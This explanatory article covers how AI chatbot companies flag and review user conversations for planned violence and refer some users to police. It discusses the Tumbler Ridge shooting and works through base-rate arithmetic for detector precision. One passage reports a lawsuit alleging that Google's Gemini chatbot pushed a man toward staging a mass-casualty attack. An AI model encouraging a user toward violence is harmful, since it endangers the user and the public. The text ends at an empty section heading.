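# Base rates and false positives in scanning AI conversations for planned violence

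## How chatbot companies look for violence in conversations

Companies that run AI chatbots search their users' conversations for signs that somebody is planning violence. Software first raises flags, which are automated signals that a message, a conversation or a whole account may indicate violence. Employees then read flagged material, and in a limited number of cases the company reports the user to the police. Such a report is called a referral. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes referrals, which a company makes on its own initiative, from handing over data in response to a warrant or an emergency request.

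Only a tiny fraction of the hundreds of millions of people who use chatbots are planning an attack. Many harmless users bring up violence because they have read the news, are writing a story, or are angry at someone. So a company has to decide how much suspicion is enough to ban a user, and how much is enough to call the police.

### The Tumbler Ridge case

Much of the public argument about referrals to police since early 2026 concerns one ChatGPT user. In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged the account of a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She had described scenarios involving gun violence over several days, according to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026). About a dozen employees debated what to do. Some read the messages as a sign of possible real-world violence and urged the company's leaders to alert Canadian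 police. OpenAI banned the account, but its leaders decided not to alert the police. On 10 February 2026 the user, by then 18, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home, then five students and an education assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself.

According to The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago*, OpenAI had identified the account for "furtherance of violent activities". Its threshold for a referral was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, and it had seen no credible or imminent planning in the messages. OpenAI told The Wall Street Journal that it weighs the risk of violence against users' privacy and the distress that an unnecessary police visit can cause a family. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, reported that the plaintiffs who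 have since sued OpenAI allege that its investigators recommended a referral and were overruled, and that the company disputes their account of the decision.

Sixteen days after the attack, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's minister for AI, Evan Solomon, that human reviewers had decided the account broke the usage rules but did not warrant a referral to the police. She added that OpenAI had since loosened its referral criteria and would now refer the June 2025 account "if it were discovered today". In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting law enforcement (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*).

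It is unclear exactly when the rules changed. O'Leary wrote only that work with outside experts on the criteria had begun "several months ago", and OpenAI did not answer when Global News asked for the date. The date matters because, if the looser rule was already in force before February, OpenAI held records for part of the time before the attack of an account it would have referred if the case had been new. A new threshold does not affect old cases unless someone reviews them again. Solomon seems to have had this in mind in March, when he asked the company to re-examine every message it had flagged in the past year, according to *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026).

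The miss came late in the process, after software had flagged the account and people had read it closely enough to argue about it. A more sensitive detector would have made no difference in June 2025. Cheon and colleagues also attribute the miss to the company's threshold for making a referral.

That holds for the account OpenAI banned, but it may not hold for the one she opened afterwards. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who return, but that it found the second account only after the shooter's name became public. OpenAI has not said whether its systems ever flagged that account, according to Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI*. If they never did, the software also failed, on a user the company had already judged dangerous enough to ban.

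It is also unclear what a referral in June would have achieved. The local police already knew the user. The Wall Street Journal reported that officers had visited her home several times over mental-health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it. US prosecutors, who charged an alleged accomplice in October 2026, say the pair began discussing preparations in messages in November 2025, five months after the ban. OpenAI's reviewers may have been right that no imminent plan existed when they looked, although the user later killed eight people.

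### From flag to referral at OpenAI

The fullest public description of such a process is OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), which the company posted on 28 April.

The search begins with software that analyses what users write and how they behave. OpenAI lists classifiers, reasoning models, hash-matching and blocklists among its tools. A classifier is a program trained on labelled examples to score a text for a category, such as threats of violence, and it flags the text if the score passes a set threshold. A reasoning model is a language model that works through a text in intermediate steps before it answers, so it can take more of the context into account. Hash-matching compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known files, and a blocklist contains items the company has decided to catch. Both of these methods only work on material that somebody has already catalogued,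 so a plan in the user's own words is presumably left to the classifiers and reasoning models. OpenAI does not explain how it divides the work between the two.

A lower threshold for flagging conversations catches more real cases, but it also flags more harmless users. O'Leary promised the Canadian government that OpenAI would periodically reassess the thresholds its software uses for violent activity, but did not say what they were.

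Trained employees then assess the flagged conversation or account. They look at the content, the surrounding conversation and any relevant pattern of behaviour over time, and they work in secure systems with limited access to user data. OpenAI says it uses human reviewers because software can detect signals of concern without fully capturing intent. It also acknowledges that a message may seem harmless on its own but be part of a concerning pattern across a long conversation or several conversations.

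The reviewers judge from the text whether the user broke OpenAI's rules, and they also have to predict whether the user might hurt someone. A reviewer can be confident in the judgement about the rules but have very little evidence for the prediction, and this seems to have been the case in the June 2025 decision.

If the material breaks no rule or looks low-risk, the reviewers dismiss it or move it down the queue. If the user has committed a bannable offence, OpenAI aims to cut off access at once, and it may also close the user's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. Users can appeal. Most enforcement, including bans for violence, stays between the company and the user.

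A smaller set of cases gets a deeper investigation. If a case shows indicators of "potentially serious, real-world harm", investigators assess the overall risk against what OpenAI calls structured criteria, and mental-health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. Cheon and colleagues searched OpenAI's public documents for those criteria and did not find them. OpenAI notifies law enforcement when investigators conclude that a conversation indicates an imminent and credible risk of harm to others.

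That wording is nearly the same as the wording in force in June 2025, but OpenAI now treats its criteria as flexible, reasoning that a user may pose an imminent risk without ever discussing the target, means and timing of an attack in a chat. Cheon and colleagues note that this lowers the chance of missing an attack but may lead a company to refer people for what they might do, even if they wrote nothing about a plan. They would keep imminence and an identifiable target as the normal conditions and allow a narrow exception for concrete preparations. Under their proposal, a company could refer someone to the police who writes that he has bought a gun for an attack but has not picked a date, once a human reviewer has confirmed the intent from context and judged the attack a realistic possibility. The exception would not cover someone who writes "I want to kill them" in a rage and shows no sign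 of means or preparation.

Conversations about suicide and self-harm follow a separate process. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was not referring such cases to the police. It may instead alert a teenager's parents, if their accounts are linked, or, since May 2026, a contact an adult user has chosen in advance.

### What other providers say they do

Cheon and colleagues read 27 public documents from six American companies in October 2026 and found that OpenAI was the most specific. It was the only company to state that people decide on referrals, and the only one to limit them to imminent risks to life or physical safety. However, OpenAI's general privacy policy still allows it to share data with governments to protect rights and property, and the company does not say which document takes precedence.

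Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, allows itself to share data with law enforcement when it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm to a person or to property. Its terms of service also say it may report users at its "sole discretion". Anthropic (2026) states that its Safeguards Team designs the detection and monitoring used to enforce its usage rules, and that it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. The rules cover more than violence, so this total is a poor measure of how many users looked dangerous.

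Meta lists emergencies "such as risk of death or imminent bodily harm" among seven situations in which it shares information, along with fraud and the protection of its own property. It also tells users it may review their conversations with its AI by machine or by hand. Microsoft says it sometimes discloses limited information to prevent an emergency involving death or serious injury, though the statement covers the company as a whole and may not apply to its Copilot chatbot. Google and xAI have only general clauses about protecting safety, rights and property, which do not name the police as a recipient.

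Public documents are an imperfect guide to practice. In a case from September 2026, a woman in Florida wrote to Claude that she would attack the sheriff's office with a gun. Automated monitoring flagged the messages, Anthropic's staff reviewed them, and the company notified law enforcement, who arrested her on a charge of making written threats. Yet nothing in the Anthropic documents that Cheon and colleagues examined commits the company to having a person review a flag before it makes a referral.

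The companies can differ this much because the law gives them discretion. US law permits providers to make emergency disclosures but does not require them to. Giansante argued in *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada’s AI Accountability Gap* in May 2026 that no clear legal framework in Canada requires an AI company to alert anyone when its systems detect potentially dangerous behaviour.

### Four measures of a detector

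Judging whether such a system works requires a few terms from statistics, which are easiest to learn from a table of counts. Suppose a system screens 1,000 people, 10 of whom are planning violence. These numbers are invented, and people planning violence are far rarer in reality.

| | Planning violence | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | 99 | 108 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 891 | 892 |
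| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

- The **base rate** is the share of the population that truly has the property sought: 10 out of 1,000, or 1%.
- **Recall**, also called sensitivity, is the share of real cases that the system flags: 9 out of 10, or 90%.
- The **false positive rate** is the share of harmless people whom the system flags: 99 out of 990, or 10%. Each of those 99 people is a false positive.
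- **Precision**, also called positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who are real cases: 9 out of 108, or about 8%.

Recall and precision are easy to confuse because both have the same 9 people in the numerator. Recall is the share of people planning violence whom the system flagged. Precision is the share of flagged people who are planning violence, which is what a reviewer or police officer holding a flag would want to know. Recall and the false positive rate describe how the system treats people who are and aren't planning violence, respectively. Precision depends on both of those rates and on the base rate, so the same software can have quite different precision in two populations.

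The measures apply to people's decisions as well as to software, and each stage of a company's process has its own figures. If the Tumbler Ridge user is counted as a real case in June 2025, the software caught the case but the process as a whole missed it. Looser referral criteria should raise the recall of the whole process. Companies largely do not disclose the error rates of their referrals, according to a 2026 paper by T. Christakis cited by Cheon and colleagues, so outsiders cannot work out how looser criteria affect precision.

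## The argument that attackers are too rare to find by scanning

Sceptics of scanning hold that precision will be very low whatever criteria a company adopts. If one user in a million is planning an attack, even a tiny false positive rate produces far more false flags than there are attackers to find. The strongest form of the argument adds that past attacks are too few and too different from one another to train a much better detector, and that investigating false flags takes time away from real leads.

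### From psychological tests to predicted killers

The argument comes from clinical psychology. In *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, Meehl and Rosen (1955) proposed that a test used to diagnose patients and decide on their treatment is efficient only if it allows more correct decisions than the base rate alone would. Suppose 5% of a clinic's patients have a disorder. A psychologist who assumes that no patient has it is right 95% of the time, so using a test that is right about 90% of patients would lead to more mistakes.

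In the lecture slides *Base Rates and Bayes' Theorem*, Vrieze (2016) calls the no-test strategy "betting the base rate" and compares it with one scale of a widely used personality questionnaire. At one cut-off, the scale had a recall of 100% and a false positive rate of 32%. When 45% of the people tested had the condition, the scale classified 82% of them correctly, against 55% for betting the base rate. When only 16% had it, the scale classified 74% correctly, against 84% for betting the base rate.

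Meehl and Rosen also noticed that their colleagues treated recall as if it were precision, according to *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments*. A psychologist who knew that most patients with a disorder showed a certain sign would assume that most patients with the sign had the disorder. Professionals still make this mistake. *Musculoskeletal surgeons use mixed reasoning rather than pure Bayesian strategies* reports that many surgeons neglected base rates to some degree when interpreting test results. In one of its scenarios, a positive scan raises a patient's chance of having a broken wrist bone from 5% to only about 15%.

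Meehl later applied the reasoning to violence with a law professor and a psychiatrist. In *On the Justifications for Civil Commitment*, Livermore, Malmquist and Meehl (1968) asked whether the state could justify confining mentally ill people because they might kill. They assumed that one person in a thousand will kill, and imagined an exceptionally accurate test that correctly classifies 95% of killers and 95% of everyone else. If the state tests 100,000 people, the test flags 95 of the 100 future killers and 4,995 people who would never kill anyone, so its precision is just under 2%. The state would lock up more than fifty people who would never kill for each killer, even though lawyers often say that it is better for ten guilty men to go free than for one innocent man to suffer.

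They also tried narrowing the population to paranoid people, who they assumed killed five times as often as others, though they knew of no data showing this. Confining all paranoid people would then mean confining 199 harmless people for each killer. Giving the 95% test only to paranoid people would reduce that to about ten, because killers are more common among them.

### Data mining for terrorists

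After the attacks of 11 September 2001, US agencies became interested in data mining, which means searching large collections of records for patterns and making predictions from them. The best-known plan, Total Information Awareness, would have searched records about everyone for signs of terrorist plots, but Congress cut its funding in 2003. Schneier (2006) argued in *Data Mining for Terrorists* that no such system could work, however well built.

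He assumed that computers would examine a trillion events a year, or about ten emails, phone calls, purchases and the like per American per day. Ten of the trillion events belonged to real plots. He gave the system a false positive rate of 1% and a recall of 99.9%, which he considered unrealistically good. The system would still raise a billion false alarms for every plot it found, and the police would have to investigate 27 million potential plots a day. Cutting the false positive rate to one in a million would leave about 2,750 false alarms a day and would probably make the system miss some of the ten plots.

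Schneier argued that data mining works well for some problems, such as detecting credit card fraud. Thieves use about 1% of American cards each year, many thieves spend in similar ways, and a false alarm leads only to a phone call to the cardholder. Terrorist plots, however, are rare and share no well-defined profile, and a false alarm means investigating an innocent person.

In a comment on the essay, one reader fairly objected that Schneier counted cards in the fraud example but single events in the terrorism example, which makes terrorists look rarer than they are. A real plot would also leave many traces, and a system could combine the evidence about one person before raising an alarm. Counting people instead of events shrinks the pool by a factor of about 3,300, but a 1% false positive rate applied to about 300 million Americans still yields 3 million suspects.

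*Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* (Jonas and Harper, 2006), written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, used that figure of 3 million. Jonas was an IBM engineer who worked on data analysis, and Harper directed Cato's research on information policy. They mainly added an explanation of why the error rates would stay high.

Companies that predict what shoppers will buy can learn from millions of past customers, and banks can learn from many thousands of known frauds a year. Even so, only a low single-digit percentage of people respond to targeted mailings. Being wrong about more than 90% of recipients does little harm and costs the sender perhaps a dollar for each. Major terrorist incidents happen only once or twice every few years, and each is planned differently, so an algorithm has no reliable pattern to learn. Jonas and Harper thought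 that looking for unusual behaviour instead might be worse than searching at random, because plotters could beat the system by acting as normally as possible.

Jonas and Harper also described how Hank Asher, who owned the data company Seisint, searched his records for potential terrorists in the days after the 2001 attacks. He listed the 1,200 people he considered the biggest threats, and five of them were hijackers. Jonas and Harper called this a false positive rate of more than 99%. In the terms used here, the precision was about 0.4% and the false positive rate was about 0.0004%, since Asher listed roughly 1,200 harmless people out of some 300 million. He made his list when the hijackers and their methods were already known, so it is poor evidence of what he could have found in advance.

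Jonas and Harper wanted investigators to start from known suspects and follow their connections. US authorities already knew two of the 2001 hijackers as al-Qaeda associates, and one had his name and address in the San Diego phone book. Harper (2007) repeated the case against data mining in testimony to the Senate, and warned that it would expose people to investigation for entirely lawful behaviour. Taipale (2007) answered the Cato paper in part of his testimony, arguing that counterterrorism needed predictive tools.

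The shortage of examples applies only partly to chatbots. A company has plenty of violent text to train a classifier on, and a user may state an intention outright, whereas a record of a plane ticket purchase contains no such statement. But the company has very few conversations with people who later attacked someone. A classifier trained on the available text will learn to recognise talk of violence, and most people who talk about violence are not planning any.

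### Bayes' rule and a worked example

A short formula gives the precision of any detector at any base rate. Take a population of N people with base rate b. It contains b × N planners, and a system with recall r flags r × b × N of them. It also contains (1 − b) × N harmless people, and a system with false positive rate f flags f × (1 − b) × N of those. Dividing the true flags by all flags gives the precision, and N cancels out:

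precision = (r × b) / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

This is Bayes' rule, the theorem for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, with a flag as the evidence.

The rule is easier to use with odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false. A probability of 1 in 4 is the same as odds of 1 to 3. Dividing the true flags by the false flags, instead of by all flags, gives:

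(r × b) / (f × (1 − b)) = b / (1 − b) × r / f

The left side is the posterior odds, the odds that a person is a planner once the system has flagged them. On the right, b / (1 − b) is the prior odds, the odds before the flag, and r / f is the **likelihood ratio**, which is how many times more likely the system is to flag a real case than a harmless one. So the posterior odds equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Pauker (2005), in *The Clinical Interpretation of Research*, recommended this form to medical researchers as the simpler one.

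The odds form of Bayes' theorem separates the detector's effect from the population's. Vrieze gives the example of a test with a recall of 87.5% and a false positive rate of 10%, which give it a likelihood ratio of 8.75. A patient who tests positive has an 8% chance of having the disease in a clinic where 1% of patients have it, and a 74% chance in a clinic where 25% do.

Suppose that 1 billion people use a chatbot in a year and 1,000 of them are planning an attack. The software screens each user once, with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. All of these numbers are assumptions, and it is difficult to determine how many users really plan violence. The software flags 900 of the planners and 0.1% of the 999,999,000 harmless users, which is about 1,000,000 people. Its precision is therefore about 0.09%, or one planner in roughly 1,100 flags. In odds form, prior odds of 1 to 999,999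 multiplied by a likelihood ratio of 900 give the same result, about 1 to 1,111.

This software would fail Meehl and Rosen's test. It makes about a million mistakes, whereas a company that flagged nobody would make only 1,000. But the test counts a missed attack and a needless flag as one mistake each, and few people would weigh them equally.

The next table changes one input at a time, by a factor of ten where possible.

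| Change to the example | True flags | False flags (about) | Precision (about) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 900 | 1,000,000 | 0.09% |
| 10,000 planners | 9,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.9% |
| 100 planners | 90 | 1,000,000 | 0.009% |
| False positive rate of 0.01% | 900 | 100,000 | 0.9% |
| False positive rate of 1% | 900 | 10,000,000 | 0.009% |
| Recall of 9% | 90 | 1,000,000 | 0.009% |
| Recall of 100% | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.1% |

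As long as false flags vastly outnumber true ones, a tenfold change in any input changes precision about tenfold. Recall is already 90% and can rise almost no further, so a company that wants much better precision has to cut its false positive rate or screen a group in which planners are more common.

If a higher threshold reduced false positives tenfold and halved recall to 45%, precision would rise from 0.09% to about 0.45%, but the software would miss 550 planners instead of 100.

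A rough estimate of the number of planners is enough to check claims about such a system's precision. If the system flags a million people and only 1,000 planners exist, its precision cannot exceed 0.1%, however the software works. A company knows how many people it flags, so the number of planners is the only figure it has to estimate.

The example screens each user only once, which keeps the number of false positives low. Suppose instead that each user has 100 conversations a year and the software wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless conversations. If these errors were independent, the software would flag almost 10% of harmless users at least once, or about 95 million people. The real number would be lower because the errors would not be independent. One crime novelist, for example, might set off dozens of flags. A false positive rate is hard to interpret unless the company says whether it applies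 to messages, conversations or users.

### The likelihood ratio wall

*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) uses the odds form of Bayes' rule to calculate how strong a detector must be to reach a chosen precision. The paper is about pretrial risk assessment tools, which American courts use to score defendants when deciding whom to jail before trial. Courts want to know who will commit a violent crime if released, but in most places police re-arrest only 2% to 5% of released defendants for a violent felony before trial.

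For a target precision p and a base rate b, the bound is:

likelihood ratio ≥ p / (1 − p) × (1 − b) / b

The odds after a flag are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. For a flag to be right at least half the time, the odds after it must be at least 1 to 1, so the likelihood ratio must be at least as large as the prior odds against the person being a true case. At a base rate of 3%, those odds are 97 to 3, so the tool needs a likelihood ratio of at least about 32. A precision of 75% requires odds of 3 to 1 after the flag, which triples the required likelihood ratio to 97. This proof doesn't depend on how the tool works, so the bound applies equally to a points score, a neural network and a judge's intuition.

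Pollanen estimates that existing tools achieve likelihood ratios of about 2 to 6. Part of that range is inferred from other statistics, because validation studies rarely report precision. Pollanen calculates one value directly, from public data on COMPAS, a commercial tool, in Broward County, Florida. COMPAS gave a high-risk label to 39.6% of the defendants who went on to be violent and 9.2% of those who did not, a likelihood ratio of 4.3. Its precision was 47%, but the data defined violent reoffending broadly, with a base rate of 17.3%. At a base rate of 3%, the same likelihood ratio gives a precision of about 12%.

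Recalibrating the scores, which means rescaling them so that a score of 10% corresponds to a 10% chance of violence, would make them more accurate but would not fix this. Pollanen proves that recalibration cannot raise the likelihood ratio. Rescaling leaves people in the same order of risk, so any group that a threshold picks out on the new scale is one that some threshold already picked out on the old scale. In the chatbot example, recalibrated software would correctly give its flags an average probability of about 0.09%, but it would still flag the same million people.

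Pollanen also shows that one tool can have very different precision in two groups with the same base rate. He imagines a tool that counts risk markers such as past arrests, and two groups in which 3% of people will be violent. The police watch one group more closely, so its harmless members collect more markers. With recall fixed at 62.4% in both groups, the less-policed group has a false positive rate of 1.1% and precision of 64%, while the other has a false positive rate of 14.8% and precision of 11%. The model is simplified, but something similar probably happens with chatbots. Users who write about violence for work, or who write a lot, have more chances to trigger a classifier, and an average false positive rate doesn't show how many of the false positives fall on them.

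Pollanen's table of requirements goes no lower than a base rate of 1%, where 50% precision requires a likelihood ratio of 99. The formula also works at one in a million. The table below keeps the assumed billion users, 1,000 planners and 90% recall, and shows how few harmless people the software could flag and still reach a given precision.

| Target precision | Likelihood ratio needed (about) | Most false flags allowed |
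|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 89,100 |
| 10% | 111,000 | 8,100 |
| 50% | 1,000,000 | 900 |
| 90% | 9,000,000 | 100 |

The software in the example has a likelihood ratio of 900, which is 150 times the best figure Pollanen gives for pretrial tools. For half of its flags to be correct, that ratio would need to be about 1,100 times higher, and the software would have to wrongly flag fewer than one harmless user in a million.

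The same algebra applies to chatbots, but the figure of 2 to 6 does not, because pretrial tools rely on criminal history and other administrative records, which are weak evidence about what somebody will do next. A conversation in which a user names a school, a date and a gun is much stronger evidence than a list of old arrests. Pollanen's bound shows how strong the evidence must be, but it doesn't limit how strong the evidence in a conversation can be.

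### Why a high AUC is weak evidence

Developers often summarise a detector with a single number, the AUC ("area under the curve"). The curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold varies. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen real case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It is 0.5 for a detector that guesses at random and 1 for a perfect one.

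A tool's precision falls as real cases become rarer, but its AUC stays the same because the AUC compares one real case with one harmless case. Pollanen estimates that a tool with an AUC of 0.70 would have a precision of about 70% if half the population were real cases, and about 10% if 3% were.

An AUC of 0.99, though high, means that a random harmless user outscores a random planner 1% of the time. Among a billion users, reviewers working down from the top of the list would therefore have to get through an average of 10 million harmless users to reach any given planner.

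That average can also mislead in the other direction. A detector that ranks 98% of planners above every harmless user and scatters the other 2% at random has an AUC of 0.99, and with the right threshold it would catch 980 of the 1,000 planners without a false flag. A detector that places every planner just below the top 1% of harmless users also has an AUC of 0.99, but it would flag 10 million harmless people before it caught anyone. A company that can act on only a tiny fraction of its users needs to know how the detector performs at the very top of the ranking, but the AUC averages over the whole ranking.

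A buyer or regulator would learn more from the recall and false positive rate at the threshold the company uses, along with the precision they imply at a stated base rate. In *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026) similarly want developers of software that detects faked video and audio to report precision at the base rate they expect in real use, because good benchmark scores do not show that a detector will prevent fraud.

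### What low precision leaves open

A flag can be useful even when its precision is low. In the worked example, a random user has a one-in-a-million chance of being a planner, while a flagged user has a chance of about 1 in 1,100, which is about 900 times higher. Searching only flagged users narrows the pool from a billion people to about a million, and that pool still includes 900 of the 1,000 planners.

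People made this reply to the sceptics early on. One reader of Schneier's *Terrorists, Data Mining, and the Base Rate Fallacy* (2006) commented that 3 million false positives would be a problem, but that a system with 30,000 might be useful. Abbott Analytics (2010), a data-mining blog, quoted an employee of the US National Security Agency who expected to be wrong 99% of the time, but thought that "1 percent is far better than 1 in 100 million". On those numbers, the agency's flag would raise the odds about a million-fold. Even Asher's list, which Jonas and Harper presented as a failure, raised the odds that a person on it was a hijacker by a factor of about 66,000, although Asher had the benefit of hindsight.

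So "useless", Schneier's word for a system flooded with false alarms, is too strong a general conclusion to draw from the arithmetic. A flag with a precision of 0.09% would be a terrible reason to send police to someone's door, because they would visit about 1,100 harmless people for each planner. It might still justify having a slower, more careful program reread the conversation, if that program can tell planners from the other people flagged. Pollanen similarly limits the paper's conclusions to high-confidence decisions about individuals, such as detention, and doesn't rule out predictive models for milder interventions.

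The sceptics can still reply that nobody has shown a likelihood ratio of 900 to be realistic. A company can measure its false positive rate quite well, since nearly everyone it flags is harmless. It can only measure recall on people it knows were planning attacks, and it knows of very few. If software had flagged nine of ten known attackers, its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to almost 100%. That uncertainty changes the likelihood ratio by less than a factor of two, which is small compared with the other unknowns. Jonas and Harper raised the more serious worry that the next attacker may not resemble the last ten.

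## The argument for scanning and telling the police

If attackers reveal their intentions beforehand, it matters less that the next one may not resemble the last ten. The psychologists, police officers and school staff who work in threat assessment mostly agree with the sceptics that attackers fit no useful profile. They judge whether a particular person is moving towards violence by what that person has said and done, and they have found that many attackers tell somebody about their plans.

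Supporters of referrals extend this finding to chatbots. They argue that if some attackers now describe their plans to a chatbot, the company has far better evidence of intent than a phone record or a purchase could provide. They consider the harm to a user of having software flag a conversation and an employee read it small compared with the deaths from a missed attack. OpenAI has moved towards this view since the Tumbler Ridge attack. The families suing the company make the same argument about a single user.

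### Attackers who disclose their plans

When an attacker reveals their intent to someone else before the attack, researchers call it **leakage**. *The Final Report and Findings of the Safe School Initiative* (Vossekuil, Fein, Reddy and colleagues, 2002), a study for the US Secret Service and the Department of Education, examined 37 attacks on American schools between 1974 and 2000. In 30 of them (81%), at least one other person knew that the attacker was thinking about or planning an attack. That person was nearly always a friend, schoolmate or sibling. Only 17% of the attackers had threatened their targets directly, so a school that waited for a direct threat would have missed most of them.

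Adults seem to leak less often. The FBI's *A Study of the Pre-Attack Behaviors of Active Shooters in the United States* (Silver, Simons and Craun, 2018) examined 63 people who had opened fire in public places. It found leakage in 56% of cases, including seven of the eight shooters under 18 and about half of the adults. *Communication of Intent to Do Harm Preceding Mass Public Shootings in the United States* (Peterson, Erickson, Knapp and colleagues, 2021) found it in nearly half of 170 mass shooters since 1966.

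The FBI study also suggests why a company might be more useful than a friend. For 54% of the shooters, at least one person who noticed worrying behaviour did nothing about it, and people told the police about only 41%. A paid reviewer has less reason to ignore such behaviour than a friend, who may not want to believe the worst or may be afraid of getting someone into trouble.

However, all three studies start from people who attacked, so they cannot be used to estimate how many other people say similar things and never hurt anyone. They do provide an estimate of how many attackers leak, which limits the recall of any search for leakage. Reading the 56% as the chance that someone who leaks will attack would repeat the mistake that Meehl and Rosen noticed among psychologists. Hindsight also affects the counts, because investigators who know what a student did will count as leakage a remark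 that his friends had reasonably taken for a joke.

Violent thoughts are common among people who never act on them. *Homicidal Fantasies* (Kenrick and Sheets, 1993) found that 73% of the male undergraduates surveyed and 66% of the female ones had imagined killing someone at least once. Most of them presumably kept it to themselves, but people tell a chatbot things they would not say to a friend.

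Explicit threats are rarer, and most of those are not carried out either. *Guidelines for Student Threat Assessment* (Cornell, Sheras, Kaplan and colleagues, 2004) reports on 188 threats of violence by students in 35 schools over one school year. School staff quickly resolved 70% of them as passing outbursts or jokes and treated the other 30% as more serious. No student carried out the threat. Zero out of 188 is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.6%. The schools also responded to every threat, so a few students might have gone further if nobody had stepped in.

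What these findings imply for a chatbot company depends almost entirely on how many harmless users write things that look like disclosures of a planned attack, and nobody has published that number. Suppose that one user in a million is planning an attack and that 56% of planners disclose it to the chatbot. If one harmless user in 1,000 writes something that looks like a disclosure, the likelihood ratio is 560, and only about one in 1,800 of the people who appear to disclose a plan has one. If only one harmless user in a million does, the share is about 36%. Leakage therefore helps a lot if planners write things that almost nobody else writes, but little if they write what angry people generally write.

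It is also uncertain whether attackers leak their plans to chatbots as they do to friends. Some may tell a chatbot what they would hide from everyone they know, while others may stay quiet after reading that the company reports users to the police.

### What months of conversation add

Supporters of scanning reasonably argue that a chatbot company rarely has to judge angry talk from a single sentence. It can see whether a user keeps writing about the same person for weeks, and whether the messages shift from feelings to places, times and weapons, details that someone who is only angry usually doesn't work out.

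The ChatGPT conversations of the man accused of the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University show how hard the judgement can still be. He had more than 270 in the year before the attack, according to *Young Man in Palm Beach Sentenced for Using ChatGPT to Plot Ex-Girlfriend's* (Lopez, 2026). In 2024 he asked whether the Oklahoma City bombing was justified and what separates the American Revolution from modern terrorism. He also asked about terrorist plots in a Call of Duty game. In March 2025 he asked about notable American terrorists, and then whether people considered the Columbine and Virginia Tech attackers to be terrorists. *FSU shooting suspect used ChatGPT to help plan fatal attack* (ClickOrlando, 2026) took these questions from court records.

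A student writing an essay on political violence could have asked all of these questions, though they look ominous after the shooting. Software that tracks a user over time might have flagged the cluster in March, but it would also flag students researching their essays. According to the headline, he also used ChatGPT to help plan the attack. Those exchanges were presumably better evidence, but the police have the most time to act when the conversation is most ambiguous.

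### The cost of a flag and the cost of a miss

OpenAI's reviewers can dismiss a flag without the user ever knowing. On this view, the harm of a wrong flag is that a stranger bound by confidentiality rules reads a private conversation. That is less than the harm of confinement, which Livermore and colleagues were weighing, though opponents of monitoring dispute that it is small.

A wrong referral does more harm, because it can put armed officers at the door of someone who has done nothing. Supporters reply that missing a real planner is so much worse that preventing one killing justifies many needless visits. Suppose that 10% of referrals concern real planners and that the police stop half of those. The company would then prevent one attack for every 20 referrals, which many people would accept. If OpenAI instead referred everyone whom the software in the earlier example flagged, at a precision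 of 0.09%, it would make more than 2,200 referrals for each attack prevented. The argument therefore holds only if reviewers remove nearly all of the false positives before referral.

There is also a good argument against only banning a dangerous user. A ban does nothing to protect the intended victim, and the user can open another account, as the Tumbler Ridge user did. It also ends the conversation in which the company could see the danger growing.

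OpenAI has since added measures that fall between a ban and a referral. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat if a user seems fixated on violence or on seriously harming someone, and that OpenAI may pause the account if this keeps happening. These measures have the same weakness as a ban, since the user can carry on elsewhere. In July, OpenAI also began alerting parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence. This is more promising in this respect, because at least one person who can do something will know.

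### Lawsuits and the pressure to report

The plaintiffs in the Tumbler Ridge suits allege that OpenAI knew enough to call the police and chose not to. Other cases mostly concern what a chatbot contributed to violence or plans for it. 虎嗅网's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026) reports that relatives of victims of the Florida State University shooting have sued OpenAI over the suspect's conversations with ChatGPT, and that Florida's attorney general has said ChatGPT would face murder charges if it were a person. Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026) describes a suit filed against Google in March 2026, which accuses its Gemini chatbot of pushing a man, who later killed himself, to stage a mass-casualty attack near Miami's airport.

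Only the first of these two complaints is an argument for referrals to the police, because a company can answer the second by making its chatbot refuse more requests without reporting anyone.

The attorney general has also opened a criminal investigation. His office demanded organisation charts and staff lists for three dates, including the day of the shooting, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026). These records would help investigators work out who was responsible for ChatGPT at the time.

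The relatives of a murdered child have an obvious reason to sue over a missed warning. Someone the police visited and then left alone has much less to gain from a lawsuit, and may never learn which company sent them. A company that expects to pay for its misses but not for its false positives will probably refer more people to the police, even if most of the extra referrals are wrong.

### More than 200 referrals in three months

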